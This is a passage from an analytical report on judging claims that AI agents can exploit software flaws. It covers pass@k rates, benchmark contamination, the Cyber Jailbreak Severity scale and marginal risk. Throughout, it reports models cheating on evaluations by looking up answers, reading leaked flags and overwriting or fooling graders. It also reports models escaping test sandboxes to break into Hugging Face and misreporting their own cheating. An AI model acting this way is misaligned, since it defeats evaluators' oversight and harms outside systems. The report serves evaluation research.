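The same group's follow-up study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), defends pass@5 as the main measure because an attacker needs only one success. This is a good argument when failures have little consequence for the attacker, as when practising on a private copy of the software. On a live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or crash the program, so the single-attempt rate matters more. Fang and colleagues reported both rates, and the higher one appeared in the headlines.

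### Selected trials and false alarms

Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. This is usually easy with an exploit, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. But a report of a possible flaw may be wrong, so somebody has to check it.

Heelan's 2025 experiments with o3 show how much checking a headline success rate can take. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a flaw he had already found by hand. He told it what class of flaw to look for and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. His benchmark of 100 runs produced 8 hits, 66 misses and 28 false alarms.

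By the pass@100 standard, o3 solved this task. But someone who did not know the answer would have received 36 reports, of which only 8 (22%) were right. When Heelan increased the code to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the known flaw in 1 run out of 100. While reading the other reports from those runs, he found the new flaw that made his post famous. He estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

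If Heelan had published only the successful report, his readers would not have known how many runs he had done. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Selection also happens across people. If a hundred researchers try a model on their own code and one of them finds something, that one is the most likely to write about it.

Because Heelan published his failures, readers can also check his comparison with other models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the known flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and he describes o3 as two to three times better. The Wilson intervals are 4% to 15% for o3 and 1% to 8% for Sonnet, so o3 was probably better, but the size of the difference is unclear. All 200 runs concerned a single flaw, so readers can't infer from them how either model would do on a different one.

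In a reply to a reader, Heelan pointed out that a model can be wrong 99% of the time and still be useful if there is a way to filter out the wrong answers. A claim about finding flaws should therefore describe how the wrong answers were filtered out, which in this case Heelan did himself.

### What later agents could do

The group's follow-up study replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explores a website and decides what to try, and a manager hands the work to six agents, most of which specialise in one type of attack. The researchers tested this team on 14 web flaws, all published after GPT-4's training cutoff. They withheld the descriptions and made sure the agents did not search for the flaws online. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts.

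This supports a weaker version of the 2024 claim, namely that GPT-4 could exploit some simple web flaws without looking up the answer. It doesn't show how much of the 87% came from copying, because the earlier agent could search.

The new study also shares several weaknesses with the old one. It has only 14 tasks, so the interval around 42% runs from roughly 21% to 67%. Four of the 14 flaws had already appeared in the first study. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased towards open-source web software. They again withheld code and prompts at OpenAI's request. They also collected background documents for the agents and supplied user accounts where an attack required one.

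The headline number changed between versions. *AutoPentest* (2025) reports that the study had 15 flaws and a success rate of 53%, whereas the version Zhu and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026 has 14 flaws and a rate of 42%. Dropping one flaw and losing a few successes lowered the rate by 11 percentage points, a change to be expected in such a small test.

The results also show how the pass@*k* formula can overestimate success. An 18% chance per attempt would give 63% over five attempts if all flaws were equally hard, but the team of agents achieved 42%. Zhu and colleagues describe two flaws that the agents never exploited because nothing on the website pointed to the page or address they needed. More attempts of the same kind would hardly have helped with those two.

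Other researchers remained cautious for some time. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) assessed 20 agents and still found "significant challenges" in getting them to turn reports of web flaws into working exploits.

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. *ExploitGym* contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn them into an attack that runs code without permission. Given one two-hour attempt per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

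These rates, 17% and 13%, are far below the 87% of 2024, but they represent a much greater ability because the tasks are harder and the agents had one attempt instead of five. Comparing success rates from different sets of tasks can therefore rank models in the wrong order. The larger sample narrows the interval, which for Mythos Preview runs from about 15% to 20%.

*ExploitGym* also shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. Each target contains a secret that an agent can read only after breaking in. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Counting every break-in would raise its success rate from 13% to 23%. The stricter rule is better for comparing models on the same flaws, but an attacker may not care which flaw works. OpenAI had the same problem with its later model GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's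 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model failed to exploit an assigned flaw and got in by recalling another known one.

Standard defences were off in the main test. When the researchers switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. But the main results may understate what the models can do, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, some models refused tasks, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours.

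Counting only successful runs understates the cost of an exploit. A successful GPT-5.5 run cost $23 on average, but the average over all 898 tasks was about $35, or some $31,000 in total. Dividing that total by the 120 successes gives roughly $260 per exploit.

Later scores on the same benchmark are higher but harder to interpret. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5, nearly twice the rate in the original study, and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In November it reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber but only 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI probably changed the time limit, the scaffold or the scoring rule between the announcements, since the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber is unlikely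 to be worse than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The percentages alone can't show which of these changed.

Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. This task is close to the 2024 one-day task, but the target is much harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had first reproduced. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to *ExploitGym*, according to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown flaws that the models used.

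AI agents can now do what the title of the 2024 paper claimed, and much more, but that does not make the original evidence sound. The later results concern other models and tasks, so they cannot show whether GPT-4 worked out its exploits or copied them. An official deciding in April 2024 whether to restrict GPT-4 would have had results on 15 selected flaws and no records to check. If later progress counted as confirmation, even careless early warnings about AI and hacking would now look well supported.

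Rohlf's conclusions need checking too. His criticism of the evidence holds up, but he also wrote that there was little evidence that language models could exploit complex or novel flaws, which has not been true for some time.

Small tests are still common. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set "at least once", a rate with a confidence interval of 72% to 97%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. The larger *ExploitGym* and Linux results make real progress easy to believe, but ten attempts per model would be weak evidence on their own.

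### What a reported rate should state

A reader cannot interpret a success rate without at least the following:

- **Tasks:** how many there were, what kind of flaws they involved, whether the usual defences were on, and what counted as a success.
- **Attempts:** how many the model had at each task, with what limit on time or computing power, and the rate for a single attempt alongside any pass@*k* figure.
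- **Selection rule:** how the testers chose the tasks, how many candidates they rejected, and whether they fixed the prompt and scaffold before seeing the results.
- **Failures:** the successes and failures on each task, including refusals and false alarms.
- **Human help:** any descriptions, documents, accounts or hints the model received, whether it could search the web, and who checked its answers.
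- **Cost:** the total for all runs, failed ones included, and the cost per success that follows from it.

Most of this fits into a sentence or two. The 2024 result could have been reported as "A GPT-4 agent with a public description of each flaw and access to web search exploited 13 of 15 reproducible open-source flaws at least once in five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, and each exploit cost $8.80."

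## Contaminated tests and false successes

A carefully reported success rate can still include successes that aren't real. A model may pass a hacking test because it memorized a published answer, because the task description reveals the answer, or because it finds a solution online during the test. It may also satisfy the grader, the program that decides whether a run has passed, without doing the task. These cases look the same in a table of results, and no single check catches all of them.

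*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist based on two requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and it should pass only if it did the task (outcome validity). The team, which includes people who worked on the GPT-4 studies, applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

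### Answers remembered from training

Models train on much of the public web, including write-ups of old flaws and code for exploiting them. Endor Labs, a software-security company, audited its own benchmark of security fixes and found that the most common confirmed form of cheating was recalling training data.

Recall is hard to detect because it leaves little trace. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task in which an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. A solution with 60 comparisons was already public. The agent submitted that solution and got full marks, though the record showed no sign that it had searched for one. A ten-line exploit produced without visible work is less suspicious than an elaborate answer produced the same way, because a good model might have written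 the exploit without recalling it.

The usual check is to test the model on tasks dated after its training cutoff, as Fang and colleagues did with 11 of their 15 flaws. This depends on the developer stating the cutoff accurately and adding no newer material in later training. Even a flaw catalogued after the cutoff may not be new to the model, because the fix may have been in the program's public code for weeks before the catalogue entry appeared, or because the flaw may closely resemble an older one.

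New tasks also become contaminated over time. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, uses 40 real flaws for which organisations paid the finders, and 85% of them became public in 2024 or 2025. That was recent for the models the researchers tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include descriptions of most of them.

Another check is to alter the task. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web software, used to store fixed secrets in its tasks. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that the benchmark now generates new secrets when a test starts, in case the old ones had entered training data. A model that has memorised an old secret can no longer use it, but one that has memorised the exploit can still succeed. To prevent that, testers have to change the flaw itself. A lower score could then mean either that the model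 had been relying on memory or that the new version is harder. Running an older model that cannot have seen the original can help separate these explanations. If it does equally well on both versions, the change probably did not affect the difficulty.

Testers can alter biology questions more easily. For o3, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into open-ended questions, mainly to make it harder and more realistic. The change would also prevent a model from succeeding just because it had memorised which option was correct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them.

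Newly written tasks are the best protection against recall, but they take expert time, and each one is new only until somebody publishes it.

### Answers given away by the task

BountyBench shows how much a description of a flaw can affect an agent's success. Zhang and colleagues gave agents up to three attempts at each flaw and varied how much information they provided. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the tasks when it had only the code and a running copy of the program, and on 67.5% when it also had the full bug report, which normally includes steps for reproducing the problem. The researchers also tested giving agents only the type of weakness, or the type and the report's title.

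They did this openly to adjust the difficulty, and there is nothing wrong with the 67.5% figure, but quoting it as the rate at which the agent hacks real systems would be misleading. As in the GPT-4 study, the drop in success without a description doesn't show how much of the exploit the description contained, because without it the agent also has to find the flaw.

Sometimes a test environment contains the answer by accident. CAISI, which later tested Fable 5's safeguards for the US government, discovered that agents had found the solution to one hacking puzzle in a configuration file left within reach. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, users found agents reading the project's history, which contained the later fix. A tester can search the environment for such answers beforehand, but an agent may look in places the tester didn't think of.

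### Answers found during the test

CAISI used an AI tool to review transcripts from its past tests, which record everything an agent did in a run. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions where the player must find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. CAISI found that GPT-5 had got the answer from the web in three cases and o3 in one. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put this at 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and call the figure a lower bound.

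Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating. They gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 Cybench puzzles, at first with no instruction about cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles, but 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Excluding those, the pass rate was 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating.

The count probably overstates cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues treat a run as cheated if the agent searched for the puzzle by name, even if it found no solution, so in some of the 78 runs the agent may have solved the puzzle itself after a useless search. Calling them all failures also understates what the models can do. When the researchers told the models not to look for solutions, the clean rate rose to 36.0%, and GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine. That gain of seven is larger than the difference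 of about four puzzles that chance alone can produce between two runs of the same model. GPT-5.4 could evidently solve puzzles on its own that it had cheated on without the instruction.

Instructions not to cheat are easy to add but don't stop all cheating. A sterner instruction, with a threat of automatic failure, cut the number of cheated passes to 11, across eight models. The number of runs in which an agent searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which an agent searched its own test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20.

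A sealed network is more reliable. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background*. But agents have legitimate reasons to use the internet, mostly to install software, so a fully sealed test may not show what they could do in practice. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run offline, but agents in hacking tests can install packages and visit sites on an approved list.

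A capable model may need only a narrow opening to escape a test environment. Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI had restricted its models to an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. It also reports a simpler failure in tests by Irregular, where a configuration error gave its models internet access even though they had been told they had none.

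Someone still has to read the transcripts, but there are too many for people to read without automated help. Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every run, then searched the text for telltale commands. When the search and the judge disagreed, they sent the run back to the judge, and a human reviewed any that remained unresolved. They added these later steps because the judge missed things in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, so it judged its own runs, a problem that the human review reduces but doesn't remove.

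Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its published figures, but it cannot be sure.

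### Passing the grader without doing the task

Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most hacking benchmarks check the result of an attack, not the method. If the server has crashed or the agent has the flag, the run passes. CAISI found false successes in 4.8% of the logs from its private version of CVE-Bench. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

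The public version, which *CVE-Bench* (Kang, 2025) describes as a set of 40 reproduced systems with real flaws, had similar faults. In nine tasks, the agent had to extract information from a database by timing its answers. The grader checked only for a pause command in the database's log, which could appear there even if the database never ran it. After the makers required stolen data as proof, success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points. In three other tasks, agents were supposed to trick a web program into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Closing that route lowered success rates by up to 10%.

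The makers noticed the second fault because an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complicated task. Similar anomalies are worth looking for in any claim, because if a model passes hard tasks but fails easy ones, the hard ones may have a shortcut.

Other benchmarks had larger errors. On the airline part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed asked for impossible things, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checked only that nothing had changed. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests used to grade its work and score 100%.

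In 2026 researchers began building agents for this purpose. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team scored 100% on six of eight well-known benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an auditing tool that found at least one major flaw in each of ten benchmarks. Where the basic design was sound, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%.

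These audits prove that the graders can be fooled, which is less than proving that a given model fooled them. Shao and colleagues separate the steps. A test has to expose a shortcut, the agent has to use it, and the grader has to give credit for the result. Only then is the score misleading, and they measure by how much:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

*S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. Where they could compare the two, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. This range describes score inflation only where a shortcut worked, not the average across the 2,385 runs they audited.

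The best way to check an exploit is to run it again on a clean system and test the outcome independently. BountyBench does this in a separate container (an isolated environment) that the agent has not touched. It runs the exploit twice, and the exploit must work on the vulnerable version of the program and fail on the repaired one. For example, one flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another user's project. An exploit of this flaw passes if it deletes the project in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. GPT-4o's flood of random data would fail this check because it would presumably bring down both versions.

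The check needs a good repair to compare against, and a previously unknown flaw may not have one yet. It also doesn't show where the exploit came from, so an exploit copied from a website passes as easily as an original one.

Testers can also set impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks. These tests show how readily a model cheats, but not which of its earlier successes were false.

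Bad graders can also make a model look less capable than it is. On OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the score of one leading agent by 28 percentage points.

### Whether a looked-up answer counts

An objection to much of this is that attackers can use search engines too, and a copied exploit can still be used to break into a hospital. CAISI accepts that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the most a model can do. Shao and colleagues, however, hold that a search can break no rules and still spoil the measurement.

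Both are right, because they are making different claims. If Q finds a published exploit, adapts it and breaks into an unpatched server, then somebody with Q and an internet connection can break into that server, and its owner has no reason to care whether Q's method was original. The transcript helps with the separate question of how much Q added beyond the baseline, since fetching a working script takes much less skill than repairing one written for a different version.

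The result cannot support any claim about flaws for which nobody has published an exploit. Those flaws are more worrying, because defenders cannot have patched a flaw they don't know about. A success rate that includes looked-up answers is also weak evidence of how a model would perform on new tasks, and a poor basis for ranking models. CAISI points out that such a comparison penalises the models that keep to the intent of the rules.

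Remembered answers are similar to answers found online, except that a model can recite a working exploit offline, so blocking its web access would not remove the danger. If the task description contains the answer, a success supports a claim only about what people who have that description could do with the model. That includes everyone if the flaw is published, but very few people if the description comes from a private bug report.

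If an exploit passed only by fooling the grader, the original claim is false, because the exploit doesn't do what the claimant says it does. The trick may still matter. GPT-4o did take the server down, although it did so by flooding it, an old attack that needs no special flaw. In the Hugging Face case, any ExploitGym answers the models stole were worthless as evidence about ExploitGym, but the theft showed that the models could break into a real company. An assessor who simply threw out those runs as invalid would have discarded the evaluation's best evidence of danger.

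### Twenty successes after the checks

A result can depend heavily on how contaminated runs are counted. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because hardly any data remained for the long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

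A smaller example shows where the differences come from. Suppose a researcher tests Q on 40 software flaws, giving it internet access and one attempt at each, and the grader passes 20. The headline is that Q can exploit half of all vulnerabilities. A second tester then searches the web and finds published exploits for 10 of the 40 flaws, including 6 that Q passed. The tester also reruns all 20 exploits on clean systems and finds that the grader wrongly passed 3 of the other 14.

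| Claim | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q passed the grader | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| Q produced a working exploit, published material allowed | 17 of 40 | 43% | 29% to 58% |
| Q produced a working exploit for a flaw with no known published one | 11 of 30 | 37% | 22% to 54% |

The last row has a different denominator because it excludes all 10 flaws with published exploits, including the 4 that Q failed as well as the 6 it passed. Removing only the 6 successes would give 11 of 34, or 32%, and understate Q's success rate. The 3 false successes stay in the denominator as failures because Q attempted those flaws and did not exploit them.

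The figure of 11 may still be too low. A published exploit existed for 6 of the flaws, but that doesn't prove that Q used it. If the transcripts show that Q opened the exploit in 4 of those runs, it could have recalled the exploit or done original work in the other 2, and the tester would need altered versions of the tasks to find out which. The tester should also retest Q on the 3 tasks with the faulty grader once the grader is repaired. Like GPT-5.4 on Cybench, Q may be able to solve them without the shortcut.

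It could also be too high, since the second tester may have missed a published exploit, perhaps one in another language or on a site that has since closed. The claim should therefore be that the tester found no published exploit, with a list of where the tester looked.

The test used 40 chosen flaws, so it never supported the claim that "Q can exploit half of all vulnerabilities", and after the checks the 50% figure no longer holds even for those 40. A defender with unpatched software should still act on the 17, whatever their origin. If even one of the 11 is original, Q can write an exploit that nobody had published. That may be the more important finding if Q's developer had said at release that Q could not do this.

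## Comparison with what other tools can already do

Even if Q wrote an exploit that nobody had published, a person with ordinary tools might be able to write the same one in an afternoon. The exploit would then show that Q is good at the task, but not that its release made anyone more dangerous. To show that, evaluators would have to compare what people can do with Q to what they can already do with other tools.

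An attacker's baseline includes the tools and help already available without the new model. A search engine supplies published instructions. A scanner checks a system for known vulnerabilities, and a fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until something breaks. Neither requires a language model. An attacker with money can hire an expert. The baseline also includes all the other AI models on the market, which are the hardest part to establish because they change from month to month.

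Without a comparison, people tend to judge an output by how alarming it looks. A page of instructions for making a poison will frighten a reader who doesn't know what a chemistry textbook contains, but a chemist may see that the page leaves out the only difficult step.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around the idea. They were writing about open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, run and retrain. Their framework has six steps:

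1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps about defences are easy to forget. A model that writes more convincing scam emails adds less risk if mail filters block the sender whatever the email says.

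Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. This does not mean the risk is low. For fake intimate images of real people, however, they thought open image generators had added considerably to the harm.

The approach has since spread to government guidance. CSIS finds a similar approach in the updated guidelines on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSIS also recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

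### The 2023 study of pandemic agents

One of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues assessed had already caused a dispute over baselines. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held an event at which participants pretended to be bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Each participant put openly malicious questions to the ordinary version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and to a version retrained not to refuse. The ordinary version usually refused, while the retrained one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus.

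Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. But their study had no control group that attempted the task using only the internet. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this a central complaint in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the evidence policy papers cited against open models. Language models learn most of their virology from public text, so a participant with a search engine might have found the same information in the same time.

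The study did compare the two versions of Llama 2, and that comparison supports one of the paper's claims well. Retraining removed the refusals, so a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on refusals to stop people from getting information out of the model. The study did not need an internet-only group to show this, but it would need one to show that the model gives people access to pandemic agents, because "access" implies something they could not already get.

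The paper's conclusion concerns future models, but its 2023 event tested only Llama 2. Adding a control group limited to search would not have changed that, but if that group had done as well, the case for worrying about later models would have had to rest on forecasts of their abilities, with little support from the experiment. Trials with human participants have since included such a group.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

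In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun work on after the Fable 5 dispute. The scale has four axes, and the baseline of what other tools can already do is decisive.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing beyond existing tools |
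| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret |

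An assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain is scored first, and a score of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known, easy trick that worked on many tasks would earn points on the other three axes even if it only let people do what they could already do. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack that appears in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

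Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Most of o3's reports in Heelan's experiments were false alarms, which would lower its capability gain.

Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a single output severe enough to need a response by itself (such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with other known ones.

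The one-way rule prevents a developer from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but it doesn't limit the scores that go into the calculation, so a developer that wants a low rating can choose a generous baseline at the start. It is also unclear whether assessors may raise a finding that stopped at zero. They should be able to, because two jailbreaks might each add nothing alone but add something together.

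Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but organisations also used its scores to decide what to fix first. According to research that Resilient Cyber cites, ranking flaws by severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because the score did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or could reach the affected system. A jailbreak score could fail in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against one that answers customers' questions.

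### The same finding at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free and very widely used logging component for Java programs. The vulnerability, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

The capability gain from the same finding depends on what other tools can do at the time. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the gain would have been large, because an attacker would have had a way into servers all over the world that defenders didn't know about. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects it, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

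This seems right as a guide to responding to the jailbreak. An urgent response would have been justified in 2021, but withdrawing the model today would protect almost nobody. However, the CJS-0 rating does not show that the model is weak. A model that works out Log4Shell from the code, without having read about it, may be able to find the next such flaw. The result would be as strong evidence of ability now as in 2021 if one could rule out that the model remembered the answer, which is nearly impossible for such a well-known flaw.

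A CJS level should therefore be recorded with a date and a list of the tools in the baseline. Otherwise, someone who finds "CJS-0" in an old file could mistake it for a statement about what the model can do.

### A baseline that keeps rising

If assessors always compare a model with the best available alternative, a danger can grow for years without any release counting as a large gain. Suppose ordinary tools can do 10 of 100 attack tasks, and an assessor counts a gain of 10 tasks as large. If five models then come out in turn, each able to do 8 more tasks than the best alternative before it, none of them counts as a large gain, even though the fifth can do 50 of the tasks.

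| Release | Tasks solved | Gain over the best earlier tool | Gain over ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Second model | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Third model | 34 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth model | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Fifth model | 50 | 8 | 40 |

No model reaches the threshold, yet by the fifth release attackers can do five times as many tasks as before. Splitting one big improvement into several small releases would also keep each release below the threshold, even if nobody intended it.

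A developer's own products also raise the baseline. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, eight models reproduced the exploit demonstration, and five of them were Anthropic's. If several companies release similar models at about the same time, each can truthfully say that its model adds little to what the others can do.

The best reply is that the moving baseline correctly answers a narrower question, which is what withdrawing a model would change if earlier models stayed available. If an official withdraws the fifth model while the fourth stays on sale, attackers lose the ability to do 8 tasks, not 40, and defenders lose whatever they were using the fifth model for. Anthropic similarly argues that when many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find it and help fix it.

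The reply doesn't work for decisions about all the models together. An authority that can set rules for every developer should care about the 40, since it could act on the whole series. An assessor can serve both purposes by reporting two gains, one over today's best alternative and one over a fixed set of tools from a stated date. The second would show growth that doesn't appear in the first, though it would not settle whether to withdraw the latest model.

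A rival model belongs in an attacker's baseline only if the attacker can get it to do the task. It does not belong if it would refuse and nobody knows how to bypass its safeguards. An assessor who runs a rival without its safeguards, or through an account with special permissions, will set the baseline too high. A model that its developer might withdraw is also a less permanent part of the baseline than one whose weights many people have already downloaded.

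### How the choice of comparison can decide the answer

"Other models can do this too" may be true and still hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose a new model succeeds at a task in 90% of attempts and an older model in 10%. The older model will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and somebody can then report that it has the capability too. But an attacker practising on a private copy of some software may need only a few dollars' worth of extra attempts to make up the difference.

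The gap between Q and R becomes much larger when an attack needs several steps in a row and any failure ends it. If Q succeeds at each step 90% of the time and R 10% of the time, Q would complete a five-step attack 59% of the time (0.9^5) and R about once in 100,000 attempts (0.1^5). If a comparison records only whether each model ever managed a single step, Q's measured capability gain over R would be zero.

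Hints can distort the result even more. In BountyBench, giving an agent the full bug report raised its success rate more than tenfold. If a tester lets Q search for a flaw unaided and then gives R a report that says where it is, R may well match Q, but the report contains the hardest part of Q's work. A tester can do this without bad faith, since they already have Q's answer and may use it to write R's instructions.

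It is just as easy to distort the comparison in the other direction. A claimant who wants Q to look exceptional can spend weeks refining Q's prompts, then compare it with an old model that is given no scaffold and only one attempt. A security firm that sells a product built on Q has a motive to do this.

Developers have the opposite motive when they score jailbreaks of their own models. A low score means less pressure to restrict the product, and the developer usually knows best which rivals to choose for the comparison. Resilient Cyber expects a scale maintained by AI companies to have the same credibility problem as software vendors' ratings of their own flaws. It proposes moving the work to an independent body, preferably the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project. The founding members of AIVSS include the post's writer and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so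 the move would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

It still makes sense to let developers do a first comparison, because they can start within hours and have records of how their model behaved before. Others can easily check the result if the developer publishes the tasks, prompts and number of attempts, or shows them privately to a tester when they are too dangerous to publish. It then matters less who did the scoring. Without those details, readers have to trust the developer's choice of baseline.

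### The GAO chatbot tests

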